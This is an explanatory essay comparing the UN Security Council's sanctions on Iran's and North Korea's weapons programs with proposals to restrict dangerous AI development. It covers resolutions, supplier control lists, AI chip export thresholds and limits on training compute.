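# Iran and North Korea sanctions as a model for restricting dangerous AI programs

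## How the Security Council sanctions a weapons program

Since 2006 the United Nations Security Council has imposed sanctions on the nuclear and missile programs of North Korea and Iran. It ordered every UN member state to stop supplying certain goods to the two countries, freeze the assets of named people and companies, and report on what it had done. The Council later went much further with North Korea and banned most of the country's exports. Several writers on AI safety now want governments to keep advanced computer chips away from anyone who would use them to build dangerous AI systems, and their proposals borrow much of their design from nuclear controls. The two sanctions regimes are probably the closest real-world test of that idea, because they involve twenty years of attempts to keep dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses, away from a determined government.

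### The power to give orders

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten. The Council's power to impose measures on all states comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations in whole or in part, stopping transport and communications, or breaking off diplomatic ties. If the Council judges such measures inadequate, Article 42 allows military action. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran all fall under Article 41.

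The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has broad discretion to decide what counts as one. In resolution 1540 of 2004, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat. The resolution named no offending country. It ordered every state to pass laws that keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control the materials that go into them. This is a precedent for finding that a whole class of technology threatens the peace, although it concerned weapons that most states had already renounced by treaty.

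Under Article 27 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945), a Chapter VII resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's abstention does not block it. Procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need only the nine votes. In June 2026, China and Russia voted against holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but the other eleven members carried the motion, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On September 17, the Council split the same way over extending the mandate of the experts who were to monitor those sanctions. That was a question of substance, so the two votes against blocked the resolution, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions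 on Iran*.

A resolution may pass without binding any member state. Article 25 of the Charter requires members to carry out the Council's "decisions", and Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, explains that lawyers look to the verb that opens each paragraph. "Decides" creates an obligation, while "urges" and "calls upon" ordinarily do not. Some governments hold that every resolution binds, but the United States has insisted that a provision binds only if it uses "decides" or an equivalent. When North Korea first threatened to leave the nuclear treaty in 1993, the Council only "called upon" it to reconsider. In July 2006, after North Korean missile launches, Russia and China agreed to resolution 1695 on condition that it leave out Chapter VII, because they feared that Washington would use Chapter VII to justify enforcing the resolution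 on its own. North Korea tested a nuclear device that October, and five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII.

The Council delegates the daily running of a sanctions regime to a committee named after the resolution that created it, such as the 1718 Committee for North Korea and the 1737 Committee for Iran. All fifteen Council members sit on each committee. The 1718 Committee's duties include acting on reports of violations, ruling on requests for exemptions and reporting to the Council every 90 days. It also designates the people, companies and ships that are subject to an asset freeze, travel ban or other measure. The committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a measure, whereas only the five permanent members can veto one in the full Council.

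### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The five states that already had nuclear weapons, also the five permanent members of the Council, promised to share civilian nuclear technology, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, and not to pass their weapons on. All other parties agreed not to have nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear work.

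The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out those inspections, called safeguards. Its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find. If the agency's Board of Governors finds a state in non-compliance, it reports the case to the Security Council. It first did so with North Korea in 1993.

### Two chains of resolutions

The Council expanded each set of sanctions in steps. Both first covered goods and people tied directly to the weapons programs, then extended to shipping and finance and, for North Korea, to whole branches of trade. The United Nations summarizes what several of the North Korea resolutions added, and *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated* (Sinaiee, 2025) does the same for Iran.

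| Target | Resolution | Date | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1718 | October 14, 2006 | Arms embargo, ban on nuclear and missile items and luxury goods, asset freeze, travel ban; sanctions committee |
| North Korea | 1874 | June 12, 2009 | Cargo inspection, including at sea; limits on financial services; panel of experts |
| North Korea | 2087 | January 22, 2013 | Clearer rules for seizing and destroying goods; sanctions evasion becomes a ground for designation |
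| North Korea | 2094 | March 7, 2013 | Targeted financial sanctions; longer lists of banned items |
| North Korea | 2270 | March 2, 2016 | Compulsory inspection of all cargo to and from the country; first restrictions on coal, minerals and fuel |
| North Korea | 2321 | November 30, 2016 | Annual cap on coal exports; suspension of most scientific cooperation |
| North Korea | 2356 | June 2, 2017 | 14 more people and 4 more entities on the sanctions list |
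| North Korea | 2371 | August 5, 2017 | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| North Korea | 2375 | September 11, 2017 | Ban on textile exports and joint ventures; curbs on work permits abroad |
| North Korea | 2397 | December 22, 2017 | Refined fuel imports capped at 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad sent home within 24 months |
| Iran | 1696 | July 31, 2006 | Demand to suspend uranium enrichment; no sanctions yet |
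| Iran | 1737 | December 23, 2006 | Ban on nuclear and missile technology; asset freeze; sanctions committee |
| Iran | 1747 | March 24, 2007 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; wider asset freeze |
| Iran | 1803 | March 3, 2008 | Cargo inspections; tighter rules for banks and dual-use items |
| Iran | 1835 | September 27, 2008 | Reaffirmation of the earlier measures, nothing new |
| Iran | 1929 | June 9, 2010 | Embargo on heavy weapons; limits on shipping, insurance and finance; panel of experts |
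| Iran | 2231 | July 20, 2015 | Endorsement of the 2015 nuclear deal; earlier sanctions lifted, with a way to bring them back |

The Council's sanctions on North Korea became much heavier than those on Iran. It never banned Iran's oil exports, but by the end of 2017 North Korea could legally sell hardly anything abroad. In *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, Rathbone and Jeydel called the North Korea measures "potentially suffocating" and could recall no recent effort to cut a country off so completely.

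All ten North Korea resolutions remain in force, but the status of the Iran resolutions is disputed. In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal and triggered snapback, the procedure in resolution 2231 that automatically restores the earlier sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions have applied again since September 27, 2025, which Russia and China deny. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports the Russian delegation's argument that resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that the Iranian nuclear question left the Council's agenda with it. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the three European states and their allies hold that snapback was valid, so only the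 paragraphs of resolution 2231 that had suspended the sanctions lapsed.

No court is likely to settle this, and governments have acted on whichever reading they prefer. Officials from the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague in January 2026 to work on applying the restored resolutions, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). In September Britain's ambassador told the Council that all member states must carry them out, while Russia's said that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran to return under any circumstances. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) noted that the 1737 Committee then had no chair or experts. The dispute has also spread beyond Iran, and in mid-August the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees in 2026, according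 to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

### One shipment, step by step

A hypothetical order shows how the parts work together. Suppose that in 2018, with all ten North Korea resolutions in force, a trading company in an Asian port orders pressure transducers from a European manufacturer. Ordinary factories use these precision gauges, and so do plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges.

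The manufacturer applies for an export license, and its government finds the gauges on the lists of nuclear-related goods that no state may supply to North Korea. A slightly less accurate model might not be listed, but the catch-all clause requires a government to block any unlisted item that it determines could contribute to North Korea's weapons programs. Both rules work only if the licensing officer knows where the gauges are going. The trading company has given the address of a local food-processing plant, so the officer approves the sale.

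Payment is the next chance to stop it. The trading company takes its instructions from a North Korean firm that the 1718 Committee has designated. The committee's list names 80 people and 75 entities, and the asset freeze also covers anyone who acts on their behalf and any business they own or control. The trading company's bank is therefore legally required to freeze its money, but a bank that checks customers only against those 155 names will miss the company, which is not on the list.

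The crate leaves Europe and changes ships on the way to North Korea. The state where it changes ships must inspect it, because resolution 2270 requires states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea, even in transit. If customs officers recognize the gauges, they must seize them and may then destroy, disable or store them, or send them to another country for disposal. The rules are weaker at sea, where the Council only "calls upon" states to inspect ships, and only with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. If the flag state refuses, it must direct the ship to a suitable port. If it does not do that either, the committee considers designating the ship.

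After the seizure, the port state must send the 1718 Committee a written report of what it found. If it doesn't, the case is likely to end as a local customs matter, and the trading company can order the goods again.

In 2018, a report of a suspected violation went to the panel of experts, a small group of independent specialists the UN appointed to investigate violations. They could ask the port state for photographs and serial numbers, ask the manufacturer who had placed the order, and follow the invoices back to the trading company and its owner, but they could not compel anyone to answer. They would then describe the case in a report to the sanctions committee and might recommend that it designate the company.

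The committee makes the final decision, and any member can stop the designation by objecting. If nobody objects, the company's name goes on the list, every state must freeze its assets, and banks that check the list will find it. The owner can register a new company the following week, so the system depends on the committee adding names faster than the target can register new companies. The committee has added very few names, and the last batch in the United Nations account, one person and 21 entities, dates from March 30, 2018.

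No UN panel has monitored the North Korea sanctions since April 30, 2024, when the panel's mandate ended after a Russian veto. That October, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced a substitute outside the UN, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea) Sanctions Fact Sheet*. The substitute, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), is made up of eleven states. It can investigate and publish, but unlike the UN panel, it does not report to the committee. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States began to seek a similar body for Iran in the fall of 2026.

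### Chips in place of centrifuges

It is easy to imagine counterparts to these measures for AI chips, computing power and the companies that develop AI. A control list could set a limit on chip speed, a designation could name an AI developer, and inspectors could visit a data center instead of a port. It is much harder to say whether any of these would work, and the answer may differ from one measure to another.

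Nobody has yet proposed a sanctions regime for dangerous AI programs to the Security Council. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that the Council has debated AI repeatedly but has done little to work out how AI might affect a finding under Article 39. A dedicated AI committee would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have, and the center expects them to resist rules on the military AI they are developing.

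The existing proposals start from a treaty or a coalition instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international inspectorate had found compliant with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the most dangerous AI development at home and withhold chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the coalition. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. This proposal comes closest to the regimes against North Korea and Iran, though it assumes that the two leading AI powers cooperate.

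The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban any training run, the computation that produces an AI model, above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility, and countries outside the treaty could not own such hardware. The treaty would also give its agency an executive council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council but no veto. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the eleven votes of September 17 would have been enough.

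## Turning suppliers' control lists into binding UN law

When the Security Council banned nuclear and missile supplies to North Korea in October 2006, it used lists of goods that groups of exporting states had already drawn up for themselves. Those states followed the lists voluntarily, and most governments had never agreed to them. The resolution obliged every UN member to keep the listed goods out of North Korea.

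### The suppliers' own lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with meetings in London in 1975. India had tested a nuclear device the year before, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The group published its first list in 1978. The list covers goods made especially for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment plants. It is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country.

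By the early 1990s it was clear that one party to the NPT, evidently Iraq, had got around this list by buying unlisted industrial goods and using them to build listed equipment. The NSG responded in 1992 with a second list covering dual-use items. The group gives this history in a paper reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

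The guidelines that accompany the lists are not legally binding. The NSG's 48 governments adopt them by consensus, but each government applies them through its own laws and decides on its own export licenses without needing the group's approval. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a separate group of 35 states, works much the same way for missiles, rockets and drones.

### How a document number creates an obligation

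The MTCR's list became a UN document, S/2006/815, the day before the Council adopted resolution 1718, after France attached it to a letter to the Council's president. The National Committee on North Korea archives it as the United Nations' *2006 List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006). A second French letter, S/2006/814, contained the two NSG lists, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254. The Council had both letters before it again that December when it voted on Iran, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2006).

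Paragraph 8 of resolution 1718 "decides" that all member states shall prevent the supply to North Korea of the items listed in S/2006/814 and S/2006/815, which contain the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The word "decides" makes the paragraph and the lists it cites binding. States are bound even if they don't belong to the NSG or the MTCR, or don't approve of them. About 145 of the UN's 193 members are outside the NSG today. China has never belonged to the MTCR, but it accepted a duty to apply the MTCR's list to North Korea when it voted for resolution 1718.

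The same list is also more restrictive in a UN resolution than in its original setting. An NSG government may approve the sale of a listed item after its officials consider the buyer's record and the stated use and obtain a written assurance that the goods will not go into a weapon. The NSG describes cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception. Resolution 1718 reversed this for North Korea, so no assurance from the buyer can make the sale of a listed item legal.

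The Council was milder with Iran at first. Resolution 1737 banned most items on the Trigger List and nearly all of those on the missile list. But a state had to block goods on the dual-use list only if it determined that they would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel) or heavy-water projects (United Nations, 2006). A government that wanted to make a sale could decide that they would not. In March 2008, resolution 1803 removed this discretion for listed dual-use goods, with a few exceptions. The main exception was for light-water reactors like the one Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr.

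### What a list entry says

Most entries on the dual-use list describe a product by its measurable performance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) control maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy suited to centrifuge rotors and missile casings, if it is "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C. This steel gains its full strength only through heat treatment, so without the words "capable of", a supplier could avoid the control by shipping it untreated and leaving that step to the customer. Pieces that measure 75 millimeters or less in every dimension are exempt.

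Frequency changers control the speed of motors, including those in gas centrifuges. The list covers one only if it has a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, operates at 600 hertz or more, and controls frequency to better than 0.2%. The strictest category in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) begins with any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers.

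With numbers like these, an exporter can check a product's data sheet against the list without knowing how to build a centrifuge, and two governments that look at the same product should reach the same answer. Export rules for AI chips use numerical thresholds for similar reasons. Thresholds and exemptions also keep ordinary trade out of the licensing system. The NSG's entry for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers applies only to pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds, which excludes the lasers factories use for cutting and welding. The entry for beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, exempts emeralds, which contain beryllium.

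The drawback of a published threshold is that suppliers also learn from it exactly what they may sell without a license. A manufacturer can build a frequency changer capable of running at 1,000 hertz and use software to hold it at 599. Most buyers would be ordinary factories, but a weapons program could buy one too and look for a way to remove the limit. The NSG evidently anticipated this. Its list also controls software designed to release the extra performance, and under a note in the list, each government judges whether a particular device meets the criteria, given its hardware and software constraints.

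Missile designers can trade payload for range, because a rocket with a lighter warhead flies farther. A supplier could offer a missile that carries 450 kilograms and claim that it falls below the MTCR's threshold. The MTCR therefore tells governments to account for this trade-off and to calculate range from the missile's design, ignoring any operating restrictions. A missile that can fly 300 kilometers only with a smaller payload still belongs to the second, less strict category, according to the MTCR's handbook (2017).

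Suppliers can also sell a controlled machine in parts. According to the NSG's general notes, trade in components should not defeat the purpose of the controls, but governments are still looking for a workable definition of a component.

### Catch-all clauses

No thresholds would have stopped purchases like Iraq's, because the goods were not on any list. In 2004 the NSG added a catch-all clause, under which its members require a license for any unlisted item that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive program. This shifts attention from the product to the buyer, so an exporter of plain steel tubes needs a license if there is reason to think they will end up in a bomb program.

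The Council wrote its own rules for unlisted goods. Resolution 1737 covered those that a state determined "would" contribute to Iran's enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work. For North Korea, resolution 2094 of 2013 only called on states to block unlisted goods, and three years later resolution 2270 required it. The North Korea test is whether an item "could" contribute to the weapons programs, which is easier to meet than "would".

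A state can avoid even the compulsory clause by not investigating the buyer. Its officials then never make the determination that the clause depends on, and it is hard to show that they broke the resolution. The NSG reduces this problem by encouraging its members to tell each other about catch-all refusals, so that a buyer refused in one country will have more trouble in the next. States outside the group are bound by the Council's clause but do not take part in this exchange.

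### Old versions and new ones

The suppliers revise their lists as technology changes. Between 2010 and 2013 the NSG reviewed both of its lists in full and agreed on 54 amendments. It then set up a standing group of technical experts, who can be asked whether entries are missing or thresholds are out of date. Since late 2016 it has revised the dual-use list at least four times, in 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

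These revisions change UN law only when the Council or the sanctions committee adopts them, because each resolution cites a particular version of a list. If the resolutions cited the lists "as amended", 48 governments could rewrite the obligations of the other 145 without asking them or the Council. But citing a fixed version means that someone has to keep it current. In resolution 2094 (2013), the Council directed the 1718 Committee to update the lists every year, and promised to do it itself within thirty days if the committee failed.

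That stopped working after a few years. In November 2025, the committee's page, the UN Security Council's *Prohibited Items*, still cited NSG lists from November 2016 and a missile list from April 2014. The NSG had replaced its 2016 dual-use list in October 2019, as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) records.

National governments are also slow, though not nearly as slow. NSG members are supposed to adopt changes as soon as possible, but the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2014), took until July 2014 to adopt changes from the group's June 2012 and June 2013 meetings. The European Union's November 2025 update adopted the NSG's dual-use list of July 2024 (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025), but by then the NSG had issued a newer list.

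Russia can also block updates to the lists themselves, because the suppliers' groups work by consensus and it belongs to both the NSG and the MTCR. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behavior for how few changes the groups agreed on in 2024. The March 2024 edition of the MTCR's list changed only the entry for maraging steel.

The outdated lists probably do little to weaken the sanctions on North Korea. The catch-all clause covers goods that the suppliers have listed since, and in December 2017 the Council banned goods in whole chapters of the customs code, including most machinery and metals. An outdated list would do much more harm to a sanctions regime that relied on it alone, especially if the technology changed quickly.

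The 1718 Committee can also add items of its own. In November 2006 it adopted a list of chemical and biological goods. Resolution 2321 of November 30, 2016 extended its work beyond weapons of mass destruction, ordering it to produce a list of dual-use goods for conventional arms within fifteen days. The committee finished on the fifteenth day, drawing on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and related technology such as electronics, computers and sensors. Two more resolutions in 2017 called for additions, which the committee published that September and October.

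The committee could work fast despite its consensus rule. The deadline and the Council's threat to take over if the committee missed it both helped. But the Council made a similar threat about the annual updates, and they lapsed anyway. No list on the committee's page is dated later than 2017. More likely, the committee moved fast because the permanent members had just negotiated the resolutions and wanted the lists.

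### The objection from outside the groups

Most governments had no part in writing these control lists. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have long complained that it makes rules for them without their participation and aims to deny them the benefits of nuclear technology. In its 2026 paper, the NSG acknowledges the complaint and replies that its members are only carrying out their duties as suppliers, that the guidelines exist partly to make peaceful trade easier, and that confidential meetings help members reach consensus. It publishes every change and holds seminars for outsiders. The Wassenaar Arrangement also briefs non-members on recent changes to its lists.

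This answers the charge of bad motives better than the charge of exclusion, because outsiders hear about the changes after the members have decided on them. The complaint about exclusion also has more force once the Council adopts a list, because resolution 1718 binds countries outside the NSG that are otherwise free to ignore the group's guidelines.

The Council has a better defense than the NSG does. Every UN member accepted in the Charter that the Council may give binding orders, and ten of the Council's fifteen members are elected. Resolutions 1718 and 1737 both passed unanimously. They also apply the suppliers' lists only to trade with North Korea and Iran, so other states outside the supplier groups can still buy listed goods for their own use on whatever terms their suppliers set. A Council resolution that used a suppliers' list to restrict what most of the world could buy would be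 much harder to defend.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran a limited nuclear program, so it needed a legal way to buy some of the listed goods. Resolution 2231 created one, called the procurement channel. A state that wanted to let a company sell Iran a listed nuclear or dual-use item sent the Council a proposal describing the item, its user and its purpose. The proposal then went to a Procurement Working Group made up of the parties to the deal, including Iran, with the European Union as coordinator.

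The group had up to thirty working days to review a proposal, and one party's objection was normally enough to stop it. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days. A single permanent member could therefore protect a sale at that stage but not block one, which reversed the usual effect of the veto. After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used goods from the Trigger List. Iran had to let the exporting state check how dual-use goods were used.

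The channel handled only dozens of proposals in almost ten years. From May 9, 2018, it operated without the United States, which had left the deal (report to the UN Security Council, 2025). Washington also restored its own sanctions, so a company could still face American penalties for a sale the UN had approved.

The channel is now closed whether or not snapback was valid. If resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, as Russia argues, the channel expired with it. If snapback was valid, it ended the channel and restored the older resolutions, along with the versions of the lists they cite. Resolution 1929, which the Council adopted on June 9, 2010, cites the seventh revision of the NSG's dual-use list, and the eighth came out three weeks later.

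## Writing a control list for AI chips and computing power

No group of supplier states has drawn up a control list for AI chips. The closest model is the US list of controlled goods, kept by the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The list's entry for frequency changers repeats the thresholds of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. AI chips have had their own entry, 3A090, in the same category since October 2022. An international entry would probably start from 3A090, because chipmakers already measure their products against it.

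### Two numbers for each chip

The entry scores a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). An AI chip typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so its score is about the same for both. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts.

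Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that many AI developers still use as a unit of measurement, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the values in a calculation because they are zero. TPP is based on the speed without this shortcut.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. Only silicon made with advanced transistors counts toward the area. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters:

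15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Without a density test, a manufacturer could divide one large processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the customer could reconnect them. A density test addresses this because dividing a processor lowers its TPP but leaves its density unchanged.

BIS set the present thresholds in October 2023, when it replaced the original entry with two simpler paragraphs (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A chip needs a license if it fits any row of this table.

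| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Only the first row applies to chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It already covers a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300. Nvidia released a slower version for China that scores about 4,700. As hardware improves, a fixed limit on chip speed will cover more ordinary products, and regulators will have to keep raising it or handle more license applications.

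### A chip made to fit the rule

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as its existing A100 but exchanged data at only 400. BIS dropped the data exchange test in 2023 and introduced performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, using the same 814-square-millimeter processor as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled:

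296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 falls below the limit in the third row of the table by 32 points of TPP and below the limit in the last row by 0.3 points of density. A chip is very unlikely to come this close to two limits by accident.

Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the H100 reads 3,350. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model for a single user, because the chip must read the entire model from memory for each token, which is roughly a word. If the model fills 70 gigabytes, the H20 can write at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users together, because each reading of the model can then be used for all of them, and processing power matters more.

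In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a memory bandwidth test to its regulations the following January, when it loosened them. Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

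BIS gave no reason for the bandwidth limit. Experience with the H20 probably explains it, and the exact figures seem to come from the two products the rule names as examples. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, just inside both limits. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which was previously the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy.

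An international list could copy several of the January rule's safeguards against redesigned chips. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by moving memory elsewhere on the board. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. For any given chip, BIS also lets China receive no more than half as much TPP as American customers have received.

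An international entry could combine these elements by covering any data center chip "capable of" a TPP of 1,600 or a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second, and any board or server that contains one. The phrase "capable of" comes from the NSG's entry for maraging steel, and would cover a chip that the manufacturer had slowed down with software. The first limit is the lowest TPP in 3A090, and the H20 would easily exceed the second.

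These limits would be too strict for ordinary trade, but they would suit sanctions against a single country, because suppliers would lose only that country's orders. BIS set its thresholds as a compromise between security and sales to China. The Security Council had no comparable trade to protect when it wrote the lists for North Korea.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An entry for individual chips does not limit how many a buyer can collect. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, so a buyer who may import any number of H20s can make up for their low speed by buying more of them, though this costs more and uses more electricity.

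A list could instead limit clusters (groups of chips that work together) by aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the limit at 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP. A November 2026 US rule on rented chips sets it at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

Governments could also limit the total number of operations used to train a model. This would target the danger more directly than limits on chips, since a patient developer can train a powerful model on a modest cluster. But it is much harder to check. A licensing officer can find a chip's TPP on a data sheet, and an inspector can count the chips in a building, but to measure a training run, the inspector must trust the developer's records or monitor the chips while they run.

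*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets two limits of this kind. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

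Existing laws have higher thresholds and milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires transparency from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither law limits the size of the models that developers may train.

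It takes two steps to convert MIRI's ban into chips and days. Suppose that 16 H100s run at half their rated 8-bit speed, the same utilization that MIRI assumes in its cost estimates:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 731 days

The same arithmetic gives the other times in this table.

| Operations | Source of the limit | On 16 H100s | On 758 H100s |
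|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI, approval and monitoring | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 10^24 | MIRI, ban | 2 years | 15 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 20 years | 5 months |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 200 years | 4 years |

A cluster small enough to escape the draft treaty's registration rule would therefore need two years to break the ban, which seems a reasonable margin. But it would need only a week to pass 10^22, so in practice the requirement to get approval for medium-sized runs would depend on the operator's honesty.

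The American limit allows much more computing power. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies and those from other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. A data center just under the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP could perform that many in about two months. The rule would seriously hinder only training runs many times larger.

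### How a compute limit loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

If that trend has continued, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 operations by about May 2026, two halvings after its release. MIRI's ban would then allow a model as capable as one it would have forbidden in 2025. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its value every two years, which would cut the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s to two in the first two years.

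The current rate could be faster or slower. The estimate predates most reasoning models, which improve through trial and error after learning to predict text and can also use more computation on each answer. A measure of text prediction captures neither improvement. If the compute needed for a given ability now falls tenfold a year, one that takes 10^25 operations today will fit within a limit of 10^24 a year from now.

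By November 2025, the 1718 Committee had not revised its nuclear lists for nine years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a compute limit left unchanged for that long would end up allowing models that would have needed more than 10,000 times the limit when it was set.

MIRI's researchers accept that models trained at the limit will become more capable. Their proposed agreement would let a small executive council, initially the United States and China, adjust the thresholds. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than controlling a list of goods.

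### The American rule on rented chips

A company can use a chip without owning it. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. US export controls therefore did not stop a data center in Malaysia from renting H100s to a Chinese company that could not have imported them. Tang and Tran called cloud services a path of least resistance for restricted buyers.

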